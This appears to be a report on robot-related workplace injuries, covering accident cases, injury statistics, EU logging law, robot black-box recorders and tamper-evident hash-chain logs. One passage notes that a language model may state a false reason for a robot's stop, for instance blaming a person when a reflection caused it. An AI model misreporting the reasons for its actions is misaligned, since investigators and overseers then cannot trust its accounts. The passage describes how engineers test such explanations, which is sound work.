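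*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 that injured operators during robot-related tasks, 355 of them in manufacturing. The yearly number ranged from 27 to 49, but these figures need some caution because the paper gives the lowest year as 2007, which is outside the period it covers. The paper also reports more accidents in Korea than in other developed countries. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Korea had one industrial robot for every ten employees in 2021, more than any other country, so it would probably have more accidents even if its robots were as safe as those elsewhere.

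### Repairs and cleared faults

Layne counted 41 deaths, and the descriptions of 24 mention maintenance. Seventeen of those 24 give the type of work, and in 12 cases the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. So at least 29% of all the deaths happened while someone was trying to get a robot working again or find out what was wrong with it.

The true share could be higher, because a short description may leave out what the person was doing. Maintenance appears in 42% of descriptions from the first half of the period and 73% from the second. The database allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, and Layne suggests that people may also have paid more attention to robots, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that repairs became more dangerous.

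Most of these deaths seem to have involved traditional industrial robots. A fence keeps people away from these robots during normal running, so repairs are one of the few times anyone comes within reach. On a shared floor, people are within reach all day, so a larger share of deaths could happen during normal running. But the forklift death shows that clearing a fault remains dangerous without a fence.

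Two recent official cases also involve machines that people were checking or that restarted. Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, a list of fatal accidents from a regional office of Japan's labour ministry, describes the death of a temporary worker on a welding line. In June 2025, the worker leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment while it was running. The robot trapped the worker, who died in hospital in January 2026. In Queensland, an industrial arm restarted in January 2025, knocked a worker over and pressed down on them, breaking three ribs. The employer, a food packaging manufacturer, pleaded guilty to a safety offence and was sentenced in July 2026, according to the Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor.

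Temporary workers may be at particular risk. In Ohio, 114 claims came from temporary employment agencies, 98 of them involving people working in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues point out that such workers often know the workplace less well and have had less safety training. For example, they may not know which stopped machines can restart by themselves. The study doesn't include the number of temporary workers near robots, so it can't show that they were at higher risk than permanent staff.

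### Robert Williams and Kenji Urada

On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan malfunctioned. According to Hackaday, Robert Williams, 25, was asked to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a storage rack where one-ton transfer vehicles were still running, and the arm of one crushed him from behind. The plant had a tag system for working safely around the robots, but nobody had taught him to use it.

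Layne calls this the first robot-related death in the United States. He adds that the robot kept working and that nobody found Williams for another 30 minutes.

The original fault was in the inventory system, and the vehicles could still move and handle parts. To recover, the plant sent a person into the vehicles' workspace without stopping them. Something similar could happen in a modern warehouse if the stock software loses track of a tote and a supervisor sends a picker to look for it. The software should close that area to vehicles before she enters, and the safety layer has to protect her even if the software fails to do so. A robot that could continue normally after hitting someone also needs a way to detect the contact, because otherwise help may arrive much too late.

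Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, died in 1981 while trying to fix a robot arm. Opening the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but he climbed over it instead. Hackaday's account doesn't explain why. He then accidentally activated the arm while it was in manual mode. His colleagues couldn't free him, and they didn't know that opening the fence would have stopped the arm.

The fence switch couldn't detect a person who had come in another way, whereas a scanner covering the floor would have. But a repair sometimes requires the robot to move while someone is close, so the scanner has to allow for that. The person inside then needs to control the movement, at low speed, with a device that stops the arm when released.

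In 1984 a 34-year-old operator in the United States crossed a rail around a die-casting robot to clean up scrap metal, instead of using the gate that would have stopped the robot. The back end of the robot crushed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. Hackaday suggests that he thought the back end was safe, but the whole machine moves, including the parts that never touch the product.

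### The robot and the box in Goseong

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, killed a man in his forties who worked for a robotics company. He had been inspecting the robot's sensors. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) gave the account that was repeated around the world, that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was handling.

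A police official contradicted this the next day. The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Security video indicated that the man had approached the robot holding a box, which probably triggered its sensors. The robot then grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. The official spoke anonymously. Police were still investigating whether the machine was defective or unsafely designed, but said early evidence pointed more to human error.

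The two accounts suggest different remedies. A better recognition system might have saved the man if the robot mistook him for a box, but if the sensor correctly detected a box, even a perfect box detector would have started the same movement. The robot needed a separate check that no person was within reach, and someone testing the sensors needed a way to keep the arm from moving. The police account is more convincing because it draws on video and fits a simple machine that only lifted boxes onto pallets. That doesn't make human error a sufficient explanation, since inspecting a sensor may well involve holding a box in front of it.

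Other workers have died after setting off a sensor that starts a machine. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), a machine operator at a fertiliser factory accidentally activated a light sensor, and the arm of a robot palletiser trapped him against steel rollers. The fence around the robot had a gap that people could squeeze through without triggering any safety device, and nobody had isolated the power. Layne mentions a US case in which a robotic platform struck a worker who had unintentionally tripped a light sensor.

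In each case, a sensor for detecting products also acted as a start signal. The safety layer should therefore block any automatic start during fault-finding, including one triggered by a sensor that is working correctly.

### Strain, pace and collisions in warehouses

A robot can also affect injuries without touching anyone. If robots bring shelves to a picker, she walks less and has fewer chances to collide with a forklift. But she may lift and reach more often, because the next shelf arrives as soon as she finishes with the last one.

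The Ohio claims show why injury totals need to be broken down by cause. Contact with objects and equipment accounts for 58%, overexertion and similar strain for 21%, and slips, trips and falls for 11%. Protective stops don't prevent strain injuries, which include those from lifting robot components and repeatedly loading parts during routine work. On average, a strain claim cost about $10,100, compared with $5,500 for a contact claim and $21,500 for a fall.

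In 165 of the 623 contact claims, the person struck against an object rather than being hit by a robot, which means that the person's own movement mainly caused the contact. Separation monitoring doesn't prevent that kind of contact.

Amazon and its critics disagree about whether the company's robotic warehouses injure more people than its conventional ones. Both sides can find a figure that supports them, depending on how they count. The following numbers are invented:

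| Measure | Conventional warehouse | Robotic warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100 workers a year | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Strains per 100 workers a year | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Other injuries per 100 workers a year | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| All injuries per 100 workers a year | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Items handled per worker | 100% | 200% |

A union could report that injuries per worker are 8% higher in the robotic warehouse, and the company could answer that collisions have halved and injuries per item are 46% lower; both would be correct. The rate per hour worked matters most to a worker deciding where to take a job. An engineer choosing a detection zone should look at collisions, since the overall injury figure could be very misleading for that purpose.

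The buildings also have to be comparable. A robotic warehouse may be newer, handle smaller items and employ less experienced staff, any of which could change its injury rate. A fairer study would compare the same buildings before and after the robots arrived, alongside buildings that stayed conventional over the same months. It would need to record the work rate too. If injuries rose only where managers had raised the target number of picks, lowering the targets would be a better remedy than adding another safety scanner.

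A company with a high injury rate can argue that it records minor injuries more thoroughly than others do. Researchers can test this by separately comparing hospital admissions and amputations, which are harder to leave out of the records. Both are rare, so the comparison needs many workers, and it would miss most strain injuries.

To reduce collisions, Amazon tested a wearable device in 2019 that alerts nearby robots to a worker's presence, according to Hackaday. The device doesn't depend on a camera recognising a person, so it is useful when a worker is behind a rack. However, it protects only those who wear it and can't reduce the strain of fast picking.

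### From counts to rates

To compare two sites, a researcher needs the number of injuries at each and the hours during which people could have been hurt. Robot operating hours are a poor substitute for these exposure hours. Suppose 100 vehicles each run for 6,000 hours a year, but people are close to them for only 5% of that time. The fleet then has 600,000 operating hours and only 30,000 exposure hours. If another site has the same operating hours and number of injuries, with people nearby half the time, its injury rate per hour of exposure is one-tenth as high.

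Injury records rarely contain those hours, and they also leave out some injuries. Suresh and colleagues note that workers may not file a claim because they fear retaliation, would lose working time or don't understand the system. The Ohio insurer doesn't cover the self-employed or many contingent workers. If two sites have the same number of injuries but workers at one report twice as many of them, that site will look twice as dangerous.

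The lack of codes for robots makes the search harder still. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a worker who died of natural causes in April 2023. The same search can miss a death caused by a robot if the inspector wrote only "conveyor" or "vehicle". Japan's accident notices have a field for the object that caused the accident, and the entry for the Shizuoka case is "industrial robot". Such a code makes cases much easier to count, though officials would still need to record whether the robot was mobile, what it was doing and whether it had just stopped. Layne reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was exploring separate codes for robots.

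A near miss, such as a picker jumping aside as a vehicle passes within 10 cm of her, does not lead to a compensation claim. She may not report it, and the vehicle's log may record the trip as successful. Sites could find many near misses automatically by logging every time the measured gap between a person and a moving robot falls below the protective separation distance. These logs would omit cases where the camera never detected the person, so workers should also be able to report near misses quickly and without blame.

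Reported near misses may rise simply because reporting has become easier. A new reporting button might raise the number from two to twenty a month without any change in the robots. Automatic counts are easier to compare over time if the site keeps the same sensors and the same definition of a near miss.

### Stops and interventions in current deployments

Companies tend to publish how much a robot moves and how often it succeeds, but these figures show little about how often it stops or needs a person. In the Siemens trial of a wheeled humanoid, a success rate just above 90% at 60 totes an hour would allow nearly 12 failures an hour, if each tote needed one pick and one placement. The success rate alone doesn't show how many of those failures the robot corrected itself, or how often someone had to reach into its workspace. Neither the figures from Plus One Robotics, which include remote help,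 nor those from Recova's learning robots include a stop rate for a warehouse aisle.

A useful site report would give the number of protective stops, remote interventions and visits by a person per 100 hours of operation, and how many of those hours the robot spent near people. It would count visits separately from remote interventions. If two robots each need help three times in 100 hours, but one needs clicks on a screen and the other needs someone to clear its gripper, the second exposes people to much more danger.

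Humanoids have very little public experience of this kind. At an auto-parts factory, Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in July 2026. The report doesn't give their operating hours, stops or interventions. A barrier is sensible while nobody has settled how a humanoid should fall safely, but injury-free work behind it can't show how the robot behaves when a picker walks past. The site could still usefully count how often people have to enter the cage to pick up a tote or lift a fallen robot.

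Makers' statements that they know of no serious injuries are also of little use without the number of hours their robots have worked around people. Suppose 100 humanoids had each worked among people for 2,000 hours without seriously hurting anyone. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one serious injury in about 67,000 hours. For someone who works beside such a robot for 2,000 hours a year, that would be a 3% chance of serious injury each year.

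Mishaps in public places attract more attention because bystanders film them. The same report mentions viral incidents in which one humanoid danced uncontrollably at a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. These incidents show that such robots can move dangerously around people, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens in a factory, where a similar movement inside a cage may be known only to the operator.

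Some companies argue that their machines are much less dangerous by design. Brad Porter, the head of Cobot, which makes wheeled robots with arms, says its robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. That should reduce the harm from a collision with the robot itself. But Cobot's robots are meant to push carts, and a cart weighing 200 kg when loaded has about 200 joules of kinetic energy at 1.4 m/s. The injury record should therefore also include the cart's weight and speed, and whether the robot was pushing it, braking or restarting when the cart hit someone.

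## Reconstructing an event and proving safe conduct

After an accident or a near miss, investigators need to know what the robot sensed, what its task software decided, what the safety layer did and who intervened. A vehicle's log can show its speed at impact and why it restarted, if its designers chose in advance to record the right data. Injury records rarely include these details.

### What the log has to contain

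| Question | Data to record |
|---|---|
| What did the robot sense? | Raw scans and camera frames from several seconds before and after the event |
| What did the task software decide? | Task, planned route, proposed and executed movements, software and model versions |
| What did the safety layer do? | Safety inputs and outputs, speed, brake state, checksum of the safety settings |
| Who intervened? | Commands, resets and restarts, with the person or program behind each |

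Every entry also needs a time, and the log should show how accurate each clock was.

Raw frames matter because a list of detected objects leaves out whatever the software failed to recognise. If the software mistook a kneeling picker for a tote, the list contains only a tote, but an investigator can recognise her in the image. The settings file has a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. If the checksum from the day of the event matches the one from the acceptance test, the protective field was almost certainly the same size on both days.

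*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends logging accidents and other events, including repeated retries, human corrections and "unsafe successes", such as when a robot delivers a tote after its arm has brushed a picker's sleeve.

No site can keep everything, since a camera that takes 30 images a second, at 100 kilobytes each, produces about 260 gigabytes a day. Saving only 30 seconds around each of 100 protective stops takes 9 gigabytes. The recorder can hold the latest images in temporary memory and save them when triggered. Besides protective stops, the triggers should include a sudden jolt and a button for workers, because a robot that fails to detect someone may not stop. Logging can also slow the robot's software, as *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) warns, so a separate recording computer is safer.

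### The stop at the blind corner

Suppose the AMR from the blind-corner calculation meets a picker. She jumps back and reports that it nearly hit her. The log might contain these entries, with distances measured from where the vehicle was when the scanner detected her:

| Time | Entry | Speed | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Something enters the protective field | 1.5 m/s | 0 m |
| 0.12 s | Safety controller commands a protective stop | 1.5 m/s | 0.18 m |
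| 0.30 s | Braking begins | 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m |
| 0.40 s | Route planner requests a stop | 1.35 m/s | 0.59 m |
| 0.63 s | Camera frame shows the picker at the edge of the path | 1.0 m/s | 0.86 m |
| 1.30 s | Standstill | 0 | 1.20 m |
| 9.0 s | Protective field clear | 0 | 1.20 m |
| 11.0 s | Automatic restart, no operator command | 0 | 1.20 m |

The scans show that she reached the path 1.0 m ahead of the vehicle's starting point. The vehicle stopped after 1.2 m, so its front went 20 cm past that spot. If she had stayed there, it would have hit her at almost 0.8 m/s, so her complaint was justified.

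The same log rules out several other explanations:

- **The route planner stopped the vehicle.** Its request came 0.28 seconds after the safety controller's command, when the vehicle was already braking.
- **The brakes were worn.** The speed fell from 1.5 m/s to zero in one second, as specified. If the brakes had managed only 1.2 m/s², the vehicle would have stopped at 1.55 seconds, after 1.39 m.
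- **Someone had shrunk the protective field.** The checksum matches the one from the acceptance test.
- **The scanner reacted late.** The raw scans before 0 s show only the rack.
- **A remote operator restarted the vehicle too early.** The restart was automatic, two seconds after the field cleared.

Every component worked as specified, but the vehicle was still going too fast for the corner. Without the log, the site might have replaced the brakes and left the speed limit unchanged.

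These conclusions depend on how closely the clocks agree. The scanner, camera and motors may each have their own, and at 1.5 m/s an error of 50 milliseconds shifts the vehicle's calculated position by 7.5 cm. When the picker reached the path, the front of the vehicle was 14 cm short of her. The vehicle had slowed to 1 m/s by then, so a 50-millisecond error in the camera's clock would change that gap by only about 5 cm. But if she got there 0.2 seconds later than the camera's clock indicates, the front was already at 1.03 m and she was about to walk into the vehicle's side.

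The log should include when each clock was last synchronised and how far it had drifted. Investigators can also compare the clocks using an event that several sensors recorded. For example, the start of braking should appear as a drop in wheel speed and a slight pitch in the camera images.

### Logs required by law

European law requires much less than this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets out two logging duties in section 1.2.1 of its Annex III:

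| Log | Machines | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the machine was sold or put into service | All | Five years after the upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | Those with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

Both logs are "exclusively" for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The section gives an injured picker no right to see them. A separate section requires machines to collect evidence of any change to their software or configuration, legitimate or not, and to be able to identify their safety software at any time.

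The vehicle at the blind corner has a conventional scanner, so only the five-year log applies. That log could show that someone had loaded new software into the scanner, but the Regulation doesn't require it to include the speeds, images and times in the table above. The one-year log could cover a person detector trained by machine learning if the detector counts as self-evolving, which is unclear for a network that no longer learns in service. Even then, section 1.2.1 doesn't specify whether the decision data must include the images or only the detector's results.

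The European Commission plans to publish a guide to the Regulation by January 2027, according to Stein and Sonnenburg (2025) in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*. A draft standard, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), covers which interventions to log, how long to store the evidence and how to protect it. Because the draft deals with accidental or malicious corruption of software and data, it should help establish who changed a protective field, but not how close a vehicle came to a picker.

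Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains. Article 19 requires these records to be kept for at least six months, according to *ComplianceAtlas* (2026). However, since the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these articles no longer apply directly to AI in machinery.

The AI rules that the Commission has to add to the Machinery Regulation must reflect Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act, as well as Article 73 on reporting serious incidents. They don't have to reflect Article 26, which obliges companies that use high-risk AI to monitor it and keep logs. A robot's manufacturer may therefore have to provide for logging without the warehouse operator having a matching duty to keep the logs. The AI Act's own logging rules apply from 2 December 2027 to other high-risk uses,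 such as software that evaluates workers' performance. A site that fed robot logs into such software could be subject to them.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy logging rules and still fail to support a legal finding. For example, the entry "vehicle stopped, 14:32:07" doesn't show whether the safety layer or the route planner stopped the vehicle.

### Black boxes for robots

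Aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 measurements. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that the box would also record the internal states of a robot's decision software, so that investigators could find out why the robot made a wrong decision.

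In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) proposed a first draft of an open standard for robot data recorders. They call the recorder "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy social robots, which interact directly with people, without one. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. Each record can contain both the position the software commanded for a motor and the position the motor reached, so an investigator can distinguish a bad command from a joint that didn't move as commanded. The format also has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, and stores the robot's time separately from the recorder's in case they differ.

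The draft would need changes for a warehouse. The sensor, motor and decision fields are all optional, so a recorder could apparently conform while storing little more than times and checksums. The draft has no standard field for a brake or a safety output. Manufacturers can add their own fields, but an investigator would need each manufacturer's key to read them. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so a vehicle that drives on after an accident could erase the evidence. A warehouse recorder should lock the records around every protective stop.

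*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a similar but simple recorder, built from a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) with a database on its memory card. A configuration file lists the data each robot provides, so engineers can adapt the recorder to another robot without redesigning it. This would suit a site with vehicles from several suppliers, though a removable memory card is a poor place to keep the only copy of the evidence.

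Investigators also have to be able to use the data. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged a mock accident in which a volunteer wore a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and witnesses, then used their accounts and the black-box data to try to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Such an exercise can expose gaps in the procedure, but it can't show how often investigators would reach the right answer after a real accident.

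IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses. A robot can score well for one group and badly for another. For example, a vehicle with a clear display may be easy for pickers to understand but leave investigators with no usable record. A buyer can use the levels to specify how much information each group should get, but must still agree with the supplier on the specific data, such as scans, brake states and clock errors.

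### Detecting changes to a log

The checksum in the draft black-box standard can reveal accidental damage to a record, but it isn't cryptographic, so anyone who edits the record can simply calculate a new one. A hash chain makes undetected editing much harder. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, describes one for robots. A cryptographic function, SHA-256, calculates a fingerprint for each record:

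$$h_i=\text{SHA256}(v_i,\,i,\,h_{i-1},\,u_i)$$

Here v<sub>i</sub> is the format version, i is the record's number, h<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous record's fingerprint and u<sub>i</sub> is the new information. If someone changes the speed in record 40, its fingerprint no longer matches. If they recalculate that fingerprint, record 41 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

Li tested the software on 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot. The software detected all 412 corruptions she introduced and reproduced the correct final state in every run, while the log took up 1.72% more space. A correctly programmed hash chain should catch any such change, so the test mainly shows that the software works as intended. Such tests can also contain mistakes. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports that a double-counting error in its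 own code had produced detection rates above 100%.

Li's software is too slow for a moving robot. It took 52 seconds to write 500 records, because it checks the whole chain before adding each one. By the end, each new record took about 0.2 seconds, and the delay keeps growing as the chain gets longer. Fingerprinting records doesn't have to be this slow. *AuditWeave* (2026), a similar system for office and data-processing software, recorded about 44,600 events per second on a single processor core.

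A hash chain can't reveal that someone has replaced the entire log with a new, consistent one. To detect this, a site needs a copy of the chain's latest fingerprint somewhere the log's owner can't change it, such as an outside server that only accepts additions. A hash chain also can't show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which applies the method to software agents, guarantees the integrity of recorded events but not that every event reaches the recorder. If a loose cable keeps the brake signal from reaching the recorder, the chain stays intact despite the missing events. The safety controller could number its messages and send one every second, even when nothing happens, so that any gap would be obvious.

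### From one stop to the whole fleet

The log of one stop covers one vehicle, but a safety case is an argument that the whole fleet is acceptably safe for its stated use. Part of that argument might be that no vehicle will hit a person at a blind corner, because the scanner detects legs, every vehicle stops within 1.2 m, and the speed limit leaves enough room. Calculations and tests support each of these points, and logs can strengthen or refute them.

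Suppose the fleet's logs contain 2,000 protective stops from 1.5 m/s, and none took more than 1.2 m. By the rule of three, at most 0.15% of comparable stops would be longer, with 95% confidence. This estimate doesn't cover heavier loads or an oily floor if the logs contain no such stops. A single stop of 1.39 m would disprove the claim that the robots always stop within 1.2 m, and the site would have to find the cause or allow for the longer distance.

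Logs can also update an estimated failure rate. One simple method treats the original estimate as if it came from a failures in b hours of operation. After another T hours with k dangerous failures, the new estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda}=\frac{a+k}{b+T}$$

If engineers treat their design calculation as equivalent to observing one dangerous failure in 2 million hours, their starting estimate is 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles adds 600,000 hours in a year. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the estimate falls to 0.38 per million hours. If one occurs, it rises to 0.77, much closer to the PL d limit of one per million but still within it. How much weight to give the design calculation is a judgement, and new safety software may make the old hours irrelevant.

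The near miss at the blind corner wouldn't count as a failure in this formula, because nothing failed, but it disproves the claim that the speed limit leaves enough room. A site that only counted failures would miss this, so it also has to compare its logs with the assumptions in the safety case. It could then lower the limit to 0.49 m/s at every similar corner and test the change before the vehicles return to normal service.

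A long period without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that it may reflect limited use, careful operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

### Objections to relying on logs

**The sensors may have missed the person.** The driverless forklift that killed a dock coordinator probably would have logged only that it detected an obstacle, the obstacle cleared and it resumed the job, which would look ordinary. Even raw frames might not have shown the man under the forks. Other data can fill some of the gap. Building cameras or another vehicle's scanner may have covered the spot, and the motor that lowers the forks may have registered unusual resistance. Witnesses remain essential, and investigators shouldn't dismiss their accounts just because the log looks normal.

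**The robot's stated reason may not be the real one.** A language model can write that the robot stopped "because a person was ahead" when a reflection caused the stop. Developers should check such explanations. If they have saved the images, the exact model version and any random settings, they can rerun the decision with the reflection removed. If the robot then drives on every time, the reflection was probably the cause. A simple safety layer rarely poses this problem, because engineers can trace its stop command to a particular input.

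**The manufacturer controls the data.** It may be the only party that can read the log, and it has an interest in the outcome. Storing fingerprints elsewhere prevents it from later rewriting the log without detection, but not from leaving out inconvenient data. Buyers can ask to receive a copy of each event record automatically, in a documented format. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators also get system documentation. At the blind corner, they would need at least the dimensions of the protective field.

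**Recording robots also means recording workers.** The images that show how a vehicle braked also show how fast a picker was working and when she took a break. *Accountability Capture* (2025) warns that keeping records for accountability can have negative effects. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes in its guidance on records that European data protection law requires companies to keep only the data they need.

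Saving images only around safety events intrudes on workers much less than saving the whole shift. If a vehicle makes 40 protective stops in an eight-hour shift and saves 30 seconds for each, it keeps 20 minutes of video instead of eight hours. The site can blur faces, replace names with codes that only investigators can match to people, and delete images that nobody needs. It should also agree with workers that managers won't use the logs to measure individual performance.

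Using the same record to prevent accidents and to assign blame creates a harder problem. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed auditing system for groups of autonomous agents, is meant to support both blame-free analysis and liability claims. That avoids keeping two sets of evidence, but a picker who expects blame for stepping out too quickly may not report the near miss. A site can promise not to discipline people for honest reports, but a court could still ask for the log.
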